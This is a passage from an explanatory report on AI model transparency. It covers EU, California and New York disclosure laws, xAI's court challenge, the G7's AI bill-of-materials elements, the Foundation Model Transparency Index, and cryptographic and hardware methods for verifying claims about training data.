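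The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, did not change Article 53's duties. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products to August 2028. In the code's main example, a national authority needs a developer's documentation to check a high-risk system that another company has built on the developer's model. Until the high-risk rules apply, most requests will probably come from the AI Office for its own purposes.

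The EU's AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

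Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned model safety and security and went to companies that the Commission has not publicly named. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a training summary or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The summary is the one document that every general-purpose model needs, whatever its size or licence, and the duty to publish it had been in effect for more than a year, though some of these companies' older models may still have been within the transition period.

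A developer that ignores a request or answers it misleadingly risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Downstream providers can also complain to the AI Office if a developer withholds documentation, which gives Annex XII some force even when the customer is too small to negotiate.

### California's training data law and xAI's challenge

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI must publish a high-level summary of the datasets behind any system they offer to Californians. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) describes the 12 topics the summary has to address. They include:

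- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the number of data points, which can be an estimate or a range
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data
- whether it contains personal information or material under copyright
- when the developer collected it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

The law covers free and paid systems released since January 2022, with no exemption for small companies or open weights. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, developers do not have to disclose weights, architecture or the full contents of their datasets. The 12 topics also do not include the proportions in which developers mixed their sources.

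Fine-tuning can bring a company under the law if it materially changes what a system does. Suppose Alder, the imaginary maker of the pharmacy model, had built it by fine-tuning Llama 2. Alder could easily describe its own pharmacy data, but it could only repeat what Meta had published about the 2 trillion tokens used to train the base model.

The summaries published so far are broad. OpenAI's summary covers its systems as a group and divides the data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI says that collection began around 2018. An author could not tell from the summary whether OpenAI had copied a particular website.

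xAI sued to block the law on 29 December 2025, three days before it took effect, as Goodwin (2026) notes. The company argued that its datasets were trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Its constitutional case has three parts. Forcing a company to describe its data would violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Destroying a trade secret by making its owner publish it would take private property without compensation. And the law is too vague for a developer to know what it has to disclose.

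California replied that the summaries are factual statements about a product, which a state can require more easily than other speech. It argued that buyers can use them to compare systems and judge where biases might come from, and that xAI had not identified any specific secret it would have to reveal.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that a training dataset could be a trade secret but found xAI's claims too general, because the company had not explained how its datasets differed from its competitors' in ways that deserved protection. He was assessing xAI's chances of winning based on an early record, and the company could still bring better evidence.

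Mondaq adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries without apparent difficulty. This gives California only limited support, because it shows that a developer can publish a vague summary without giving much away, but not that a more specific one would be harmless. No court has decided how specific the law requires a summary to be. xAI has also published a summary that names only broad groups of data. In its reply on appeal, the company argued that even a partial list of sources could show competitors what data to collect.

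The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the panel nevertheless seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had not ruled by 28 November, so developers still had to comply.

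The ruling could affect more than training data. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law modest but thinks the lawsuit is worth following for the constitutional arguments it previews. Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* worry that a broad decision for xAI, now called SpaceXAI, could undermine other states' laws. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises a brief opposing xAI that asks the court to apply a relaxed test to laws requiring accurate information about commercial products.

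### Safety frameworks in California and New York

California's SB 53, also in effect since January 2026, covers how developers manage catastrophic risks if they have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess such risks, respond to serious incidents and protect unreleased weights from theft. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report on its intended uses and their assessment of its risks. Neither document has to describe the model's architecture, training method or data sources.

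Developers can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Readers can then see that something is missing, much as they could with the "known unknown" entries that Friedman and Leiserson recommend for AIBOMs. AB 2013 has no comparable provision, which helps to explain why xAI challenged it in court on trade secret grounds.

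SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the abandoned export rule on weights and, like that rule, may exclude most of the Claude models released in 2026. Anthropic would not have to publish an SB 53 report for those models if the operations it reported include everything the law counts, such as later fine-tuning.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with legislators that brought the two laws closer, and the amended act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework, but not a model's design. They will also have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

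Federal law can override these state laws through what is called pre-emption. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment, and federal regulators to consider a national disclosure standard that would replace conflicting state rules.

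An executive order can't repeal a state law. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. Almost a year after the order, AB 2013 was still in effect, and the most serious threat to it was a private company's lawsuit.

### The G7's voluntary minimum elements

The G7's list is broader than any of these laws, but nobody has to follow it. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published "SBOM for AI: Minimum Elements", which sets out what an AIBOM should contain. The group describes the elements as guidance that creates no requirements, standards or legislation. It sorted them into seven clusters:

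| Cluster | What it records |
|---|---|
| Metadata | The inventory itself: who compiled it, when and with which tool |
| System level properties | The system's components and how data moves between them |
| Models | Each model's identity, design, training, lineage and licence |
| Datasets properties | The content, origin, sensitivity and licence of each dataset |
| Infrastructure | The software and hardware that run the system |
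| Security properties | Security measures, certifications and known weaknesses |
| Key performance indicators | Results of security tests, and operating figures such as uptime |

The models cluster has 13 elements. One covers a model's properties, such as its type of architecture, number of parameters and hyperparameters. This could include much of a configuration file, so it goes further than the EU's 20 words. Another element covers training techniques from the first training run to reinforcement learning, although a developer can link to a model card instead. The lineage element expressly includes models used for distillation as well as fine-tuning.

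For each dataset, the inventory should record where the data came from, how the developer collected and labelled it, and a hash of the file. Whoever compiles the inventory should mark a model's hash as unknown if they cannot obtain it. The clusters have no element for the computing power used in training, which makes sense for a security inventory because the number of operations would not help a company find a vulnerable component.

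Unlike the EU's form, the G7 list does not sort its entries by audience, so a developer that follows it has to decide which entries to send to which customers. Without confidentiality rules like those in Article 78, the developer may be reluctant to complete the entries on hyperparameters and data.

The group also considered an element for how much autonomy a system has, which would have helped a company estimate the damage an attacker could do by taking over, for example, an AI agent with permission to make payments. The members agreed that autonomy matters for security, but left it out as a separate element partly because different jurisdictions may deal with it in other ways, such as through safety rules. They also caution that an inventory is of little use unless an organisation connects it to tools that search for known vulnerabilities. According to *Software bill of materials (SBOM)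 for artificial intelligence* (2026), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the list is expected to change as the technology develops.

### What developers publish in practice

The most detailed measure of what developers tell the public is an index that researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Each indicator covers whether a company discloses one piece of information about its flagship model, such as the amount of computing power used in the final training run.

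Seven of the companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six. AI agents helped them search for information, but a team member checked everything the agents found. The researchers gave companies the chance to clarify their practices and disclose more.

The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The large American developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were all in the middle group, which averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

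Training data and computing power were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Twenty of the 100 indicators concern data, including the five largest sources of each kind and whether an outsider could recreate the dataset. Nine concern computing power and its environmental effects. Only one covers a detailed description of the architecture, though another covers basic properties of the model. The overall score therefore reflects openness about data and computing power much more than openness about architecture.

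Developers that release open models can still score low on disclosure. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published the weights of the models that the researchers scored, so anyone could read the configuration files, but the three companies averaged 30. IBM and AI21 Labs, which also release open models, averaged 81.

The average score on Stanford CRFM's Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell by about 17 points in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) introduced new indicators, made several existing ones harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. The fall in the average therefore doesn't measure how much less companies were disclosing.

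Individual cases are better evidence than the scores. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that its flagship model took 6 × 10²³ operations to train, and it gave estimates of the energy use and carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these figures for its newer model, even though its total score was among the highest. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so a score partly reflects how much effort a company put into reporting.

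Companies that signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher on the index than non-signatories, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. This is to be expected, since technical documentation under the code goes to regulators and customers, and the index measures only what is public. The index was published before AB 2013 took effect and before the AI Office could enforce Article 53.

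In December 2026, Anthropic told the public more about the computing power behind its Claude models than any of these laws required. But it gave only an upper limit for a group of models, whereas the AI Office can privately request the amount for each model to two significant figures.

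## Where protection and disclosure conflict, and proposals for meeting both

Anthropic published an upper limit on its computing power instead of exact figures, which gave outsiders useful information while keeping the details private. This kind of compromise is easy for some types of information and hard for others. The harm from a disclosure depends on what a competitor or attacker could do with the information, and the benefit depends on who receives it and whether they can check it.

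### Why developers resist disclosure and others demand it

Developers object that they cannot take back information once they disclose it. Documentation also gathers in one place facts that intruders would otherwise have to collect from many systems, so a complete AIBOM could show them which suppliers and software are worth attacking.

Some developers also cite safety as a reason for secrecy. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the redactions in METR's November 2026 report partly by arguing that helping others go faster would worsen the risks METR was worried about. The argument is convenient for Anthropic, because secrecy also protects its lead. It could still be right, since a published method would also reach companies with weaker safeguards.

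Security researchers reply that outsiders often find problems first. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which attackers published versions of Ultralytics, an AI software library, that secretly mined cryptocurrency. Developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, noticed a discrepancy in the published package. People working on other programs that used the library also reported mining, and the main discussion grew to more than 150 interactions. By contrast, a problem can take up to 392 days to appear in a formal vulnerability database. Downstream providers who use a closed model can report strange behaviour, but they cannot inspect the model's files to find the cause.

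Secrecy about training data can keep authors and artists from learning whether they have a legal claim. Authors sued Anthropic in 2024, and Judge William Alsup wrote in a ruling the next year that the company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. He found that training on books was fair use but that keeping the pirated library was not, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Much of the detail came from evidence that the company had to produce in court, and few authors can afford to sue to find out whether they have a claim.

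### Which information can go to which audience

Each side's case is stronger for some items than for others:

| Item | What a competitor or attacker gains | Who needs it | Suitable audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Almost nothing | Anyone who loads the file | Public |
| Parameter count | A rough idea of running costs | Buyers planning hardware | Public, or a range for a closed model |
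| Full architecture description | Design ideas and a better surrogate for attacks | Anyone who runs or tests the model | Public for open models, auditors for closed ones |
| List of data sources | Suppliers to approach or compromise | Rights holders, and buyers tracing a flaw | Regulators and auditors in full, others through specific questions |
| Known weakness | Possibly a working attack | Everyone who relies on the model | Affected customers first |

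Disclosing a hash of a model's weights creates hardly any conflict, because nobody can recover the weights from it. Disclosing the parameter count causes less conflict than the debate over it suggests. A company that runs a model on its own machines can count the parameters in the weight files, and an API customer mostly cares about price and speed, which it can check directly.

A full architecture description is more sensitive, though probably less so than the data. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared public training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 by training small models on different combinations and scoring them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The recipes included learning rates and other settings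 as well as architecture, so the gain from architecture alone was presumably smaller.

The largest of these models took 10¹⁹ operations to train, about one eight-thousandth of what Llama 2 7B needed, and closed developers may have better recipes than the public ones. Still, the result suggests that a developer with limited capacity to keep secrets should put more effort into protecting how it chooses and filters data than into hiding the number of layers.

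The list of data sources is the hardest item to handle, because it is valuable to competitors and is also what rights holders most want to see. But an author only needs to know whether the training data includes their book. A developer could answer that question without publishing the list, but it would have to check that people were asking about their own work. Otherwise a competitor could submit thousands of titles and reconstruct the list. The author would also need some reason to believe the answer.

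Security researchers usually report a flaw to the software company privately and give it time, often 90 days, to release a fix before they publish. This works less well for AI. Nguyen and colleagues found that problems in models and data often lacked concrete solutions, so a flaw may remain after 90 days. A developer could tell all its customers what kind of failure to expect and how to limit the damage, but share the exact prompt that triggers it only with people working on a fix.

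### What outsiders learned from OpenAI's loss record

A developer can also publish the results of its methods without disclosing the methods. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did this in November 2026 in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the pretraining loss of its models back to GPT-3.5. AI companies typically treat such figures as closely guarded trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

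Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* explains that a model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

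Two days later, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two connected straight lines to the record's figures for OpenAI's released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the earlier rate, a year of the recent progress would have taken about seven years.

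*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) cited the record as evidence against the idea that pretraining had stopped improving. thezvi noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, and inferred that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from reasoning. That information would have been very valuable to a competitor in 2024. By late 2026 it was mostly out of date, so the delay had removed much of the competitive harm of revealing it.

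The newest figures were more useful to competitors. HeadTopics reports that Microsoft measured its MAI-2 Base on the same test data and got 0.819, close to the score for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But Microsoft's AI chief said that different companies' scores were not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

None of these readers could tell from the curve why OpenAI's progress had accelerated. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation. The record contains no architecture, data mixture or computing figures for testing that explanation.

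The curve itself is also open to doubt. The test data come from OpenAI's private code, so most outsiders can't repeat the measurement. thezvi says OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and reports philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. METR plotted the models by release date, so a shorter wait between training and release would make the recent fall look steeper.

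Pachocki published the record to support a proposal that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they have reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own curve, but objected to basing limits on loss.

A limit on pretraining loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, because pretraining loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. It also reports Kaplan's warning that developers could manipulate the measure or avoid the limit by relying more on reinforcement learning. Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability benchmarks and outside auditors based inside the companies.

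### Redaction, confidential filing and access for auditors

The simplest remedy is to publish a redacted document and explain the redactions, as California's SB 53 allows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much depends on the terms of redaction. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

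Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers still got the main estimate, a doubling of the pace, and METR's warning that the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other researchers might have read it differently. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. Giving reasons for redactions shows readers where evidence is missing, but they still need someone to examine that evidence for them.

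Under confidential filing, a company gives regulators the full record and the public a summary or nothing. In the United States, a supplier can file the details of how it makes a drug ingredient with the Food and Drug Administration, and a drug company that buys the ingredient can refer to the file in its own application without reading it. Similarly, an AI developer could file its complete list of data sources, and a hospital software company could cite the filing when an authority assessed its product.

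This would spare the developer from trusting every customer with the list. It would also put many companies' secrets in one place, which would attract intruders. And it would help only if officials had the time and expertise to read the files. There is little experience to judge by, because the EU's AI Office sent its first requests for information only in August 2026.

An auditor can look more closely than most regulators, and METR's work at Anthropic shows how much staff time this can take. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that addressing a narrow set of questions about this one company took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, plus about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

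METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with a private one, which gave more detail on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) sets out the wording. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private report, it put its central estimate just below two and called a higher factor plausible, but said the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

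The public sentence was close to the private estimate, but readers could not have known how close to two Anthropic thought the acceleration was. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but said that they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

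Anthropic invited METR, but a company can usually choose not to invite a critical auditor back. Courts can force access, but the process is slow and adversarial. In The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, the newspaper's team searched training data on machines that OpenAI controlled. In November 2024 the newspaper's lawyers said they had spent more than 150 hours searching and that OpenAI had then erased some of their work. OpenAI blamed a change the newspaper had requested to one of the machines.

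### AIBOMs that reveal one entry at a time

Hiring an auditor is too expensive for most purchases. A cheaper possibility is an AIBOM that lets a supplier show a customer one entry and prove that the entry belongs to the complete record. Mobile driving licences use a similar technique, which lets a shop check that a customer is over 18 without learning the customer's address.

Suppose Alder, the imaginary company behind the pharmacy model, has a record listing eight datasets. It attaches a random number to each entry and hashes the two together. Then it joins the eight hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four hashes. It repeats this to get two, then one. Alder signs the last hash, called the root, and gives it to every customer. This structure is called a Merkle tree.

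A hospital asks to see the licence for the third dataset. Alder sends the third entry, its random number and three hashes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2, and one for entries 5 to 8. The hospital hashes the third entry with its random number, combines the result with each of the three hashes in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the signed root. If Alder had changed a word of the entry after signing, the hashes would not match. The hospital learns nothing about the other seven datasets.

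The proof stays small as the record grows. For a record with a million entries, it needs 20 extra hashes, or 640 bytes in a common format. Many entries are easy to guess, so without the random numbers, a competitor could hash the names of well-known data vendors and see which ones matched.

The root shows that the entry was in the record when Alder signed it, but it does not connect the record to the model. TAIBOM, a system with a public toolkit, is designed to connect the two. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) describes signed records for each dataset, the training program, the configuration, the weights and the program that runs the finished model. Each record contains hashes and refers to the records it came from. A hospital could follow these references from its copy of the weights back to the training data.

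Safronov and colleagues compare TAIBOM with model cards and two common inventory formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, on four tasks. The comparison covers features, such as whether a format links weights to data, so it gives little idea of the resources needed to run TAIBOM. They also caution that "trusted" in the system's name does not mean secure. For example, a dataset poisoned at the source would still have a valid signature.

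Radanliev and colleagues built and tested a related system that generates an AIBOM automatically while a program runs and uses a Merkle tree to tie the program's results to the record. They report that 98.7% of results were reproducible, that 96.2% of the system's matches between security flaws and components were correct, and that it reduced manual oversight by 63%. They tested it in a simulated research environment on a small model that predicts cancer outcomes, and a language model with trillions of training tokens would be a much harder test.

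Selective disclosure of this kind is still mostly a proposal in AI. In 2023 Xia, Zhang and colleagues suggested it for software inventories and discussed extending it to AIBOMs, but the large developers do not offer it to customers.

### How a buyer could check a claim about training data

Some claims concern every entry in a record, so showing one entry can't prove them. Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to test Alder's model on 600 questions from a licensing exam. If the model trained on those questions, a high score might show only that it had memorised the answers. Alder says that none of its two million training documents contains the questions, but it doesn't want to show anyone the documents.

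The pharmacy could check this with attestation from protected hardware:

1. Before training, Alder builds a Merkle tree from the documents and sends the pharmacy the signed root.
2. A protected machine reads the documents, checks them against the root and trains the model. It signs a statement with the root, a hash of the training program and a hash of the finished weights.
3. A protected machine then runs a search program whose code the pharmacy has read. It looks through the same documents for any 13 words in a row that also appear in the exam. Its signed statement contains the root, hashes of the search program and the exam, and the number of matches, which is zero.
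4. The pharmacy checks that the chip manufacturer's keys support both signatures and that both statements contain the same root. It then hashes the weights Alder delivered and compares the result with the first statement.

Alder could not search one set of documents and train on another, because the roots would differ. It could not substitute a search program that always reports zero, because the program's hash would not match. If Alder offered the model only through an API, the pharmacy would have no weights to hash, so the machine running the model would also have to attest which weights it had loaded.

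The pharmacy still has to take several things on trust. The search would miss reworded exam questions. If Alder built on another company's base model, the root would cover only Alder's own documents, and the base model might already have been trained on the exam. The training program might also read files that are not in the tree. Someone would have to inspect its code to rule this out, but that code contains Alder's unpublished attention block. Alder would probably ask an auditor to read it under a confidentiality agreement, and the pharmacy would then depend on the auditor for that program and on the hardware for everything else.

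The hardware is also vulnerable, because someone who extracted a chip's secret key, as in the TEE.fail attack, could sign false statements. The risk is greater here than when a customer protects its files from a cloud host, because Alder might own the machine and would benefit from the false statements. Running the training at an independent data centre would reduce this risk.

In 2024 tests of Nvidia's H100 chips, Zhu, Yin and colleagues found that confidential computing slowed most typical language model queries by less than 7%. Most of the delay came from moving data to and from the chip. Training a large model moves data between thousands of chips, so the figure may not apply to training.

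Apple has used attestation since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, where an iPhone sends a request only to a server that can prove which software it is running. In 2025 Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues demonstrated a prototype that runs safety tests inside protected hardware, hiding the weights from the auditor and the test questions from the developer. Both uses concern finished models. Proving how a company trained a large model is a bigger task, and no leading developer offers customers such proof.

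### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could let the pharmacy check Alder's calculation without trusting the chip. Alder would turn the calculation into a long list of additions and multiplications, publish a commitment to the secret inputs (a value that, like a hash, fixes them without revealing them), and produce a short proof that every step was correct. The pharmacy's computer would test the proof at randomly chosen points. A false calculation would fail at almost any point, so a few tests are enough.

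A proof is quick to check but slow to produce. In 2024 Sun, Li and Zhang presented zkLLM, which took less than 15 minutes to prove that a language model with 13 billion weights had calculated its output correctly, while an ordinary run of such a model takes seconds at most. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes.

Training is much harder to prove. Also in 2024, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues presented Kaizen, which proves that a developer trained a network correctly on data it had committed to. For an image classifier with 10 million weights, each update took about 15 minutes to prove, and checking the final proof took 130 milliseconds. Llama 2 needed about 500,000 updates. At 15 minutes each, the proof would take more than 14 years. The real figure would be much higher, because Llama 2 7B has over 600 times as many weights as the classifier and Meta used much larger batches. Researchers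 have strong reasons to improve these methods, and several machines could share the work, but proving training is still far too slow for a model this size.

Zero-knowledge systems such as zkLLM hide a model's weights but are designed for a checker who already knows the architecture, because the proof has to be about a particular calculation. This is a further difficulty for a company with a secret design. Hiding the architecture too is possible in principle but takes more computation. For now, zero-knowledge proofs are more practical for small claims, such as that no dataset in a signed list has a non-commercial licence.

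### Why a complete record does not make a model secure

Even a record that everyone can verify may not show whether the model is safe to use, which is a buyer's main question. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory found this when they tried to document models for their own organisation. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes three pilot projects that led to a method called AI Risk Scanning.

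In the first pilot, the researchers designed an AIBOM with ten categories, including training, testing, ethics and limits on use. They found that a model could be completely documented without anyone understanding its security. Many entries relied on publisher statements that nobody could verify, and filling in the form by hand for a large number of models would have taken too much work.

In the second pilot, the researchers used the AIBOM with the laboratory's internal AI platform and completed it for Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many questions required information that was unpublished or unverified, even though Meta had released the weights. The researchers recommended giving a source and a level of confidence for each entry, and accepting "Undisclosed by publisher" as an answer. They also wanted separate questions for developers, who control the training data, and for the companies that run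 the model.

The pilots showed that a list of ingredients does not reveal how the ingredients combine to create a vulnerability, so automatic tests replaced much of the form for the third pilot. The result has 41 fields, and a scanner fills many of them with evidence, such as the hash of each weight file or a log of blocked attempts to load an unsafe format.

Nathanson and colleagues tried their method on a compressed version of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. The scanner blocked a file in an unsafe format and another in which the researchers had changed a single byte. Ordinary format checks and hashes easily catch both problems. The method also looks for backdoors and for signs that a model trained on test questions, but the researchers treat those results as a reason to investigate further rather than as certification.

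The scanner also needs the model's files, so a customer of a closed model could not run most of the tests and would have to rely on results from the developer or an auditor. The approach therefore improves the contents of a record but does not resolve the conflict over who may inspect the model.

### Why suppliers would produce AIBOMs

Friedman and Leiserson see suppliers' weak incentive to keep better records partly as a market problem, because a vendor that carefully traces its data bears the cost but may look the same to buyers as one that doesn't. Some companies already sell tools for generating AIBOMs, and Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that says it keeps AIBOMs internally, possibly because it expects the government to require them.

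Uncertainty about what an AIBOM must contain makes matters worse. The G7's list has 48 fields, none of them mandatory, and some are so vague that two companies could fill them in quite differently. A vendor might spend too little on its AIBOM because nothing is required, or too much collecting data that doesn't help manage risk. Friedman and Leiserson would start with a smaller set of fields that companies can already complete consistently, including names, versions, suppliers, licences and hashes. They consider data origins important but harder to standardise.

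Their memo also proposes that governments and large customers create demand before there is agreement on a format, by requiring suppliers to know what is in their products and to answer questions about it, without necessarily handing over the full record. The payment card industry already requires companies to keep an inventory of their custom software. In the memo's AI example, a European company worries about data collected outside any data protection regime. It asks the supplier for an attestation (here a formal statement, not one from hardware), a certificate or an assessment by a third party, rather than the data's full history.

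Having suppliers answer customers' questions about their data suits developers that treat their data sources as trade secrets. It also gives them a reason to keep good records, since searchable records make the questions easier to answer. The weakness is that customers see only the answers. Friedman and Leiserson suggest that contract law and penalties for false claims could discourage lying, but penalties work only if someone discovers the lie. They also acknowledge that vague requirements could leave suppliers with too little incentive to collect and keep the data.

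They therefore recommend working on both at once. A group of developers, customers and security experts would agree on the minimum contents of an AIBOM, while early purchasing rules would give suppliers a reason to take part. Ordinary software inventories developed through a similar process, although much of that software was open to inspection. A buyer of closed AI models may have only a few possible suppliers, and a supplier that refuses to answer may not lose the sale.
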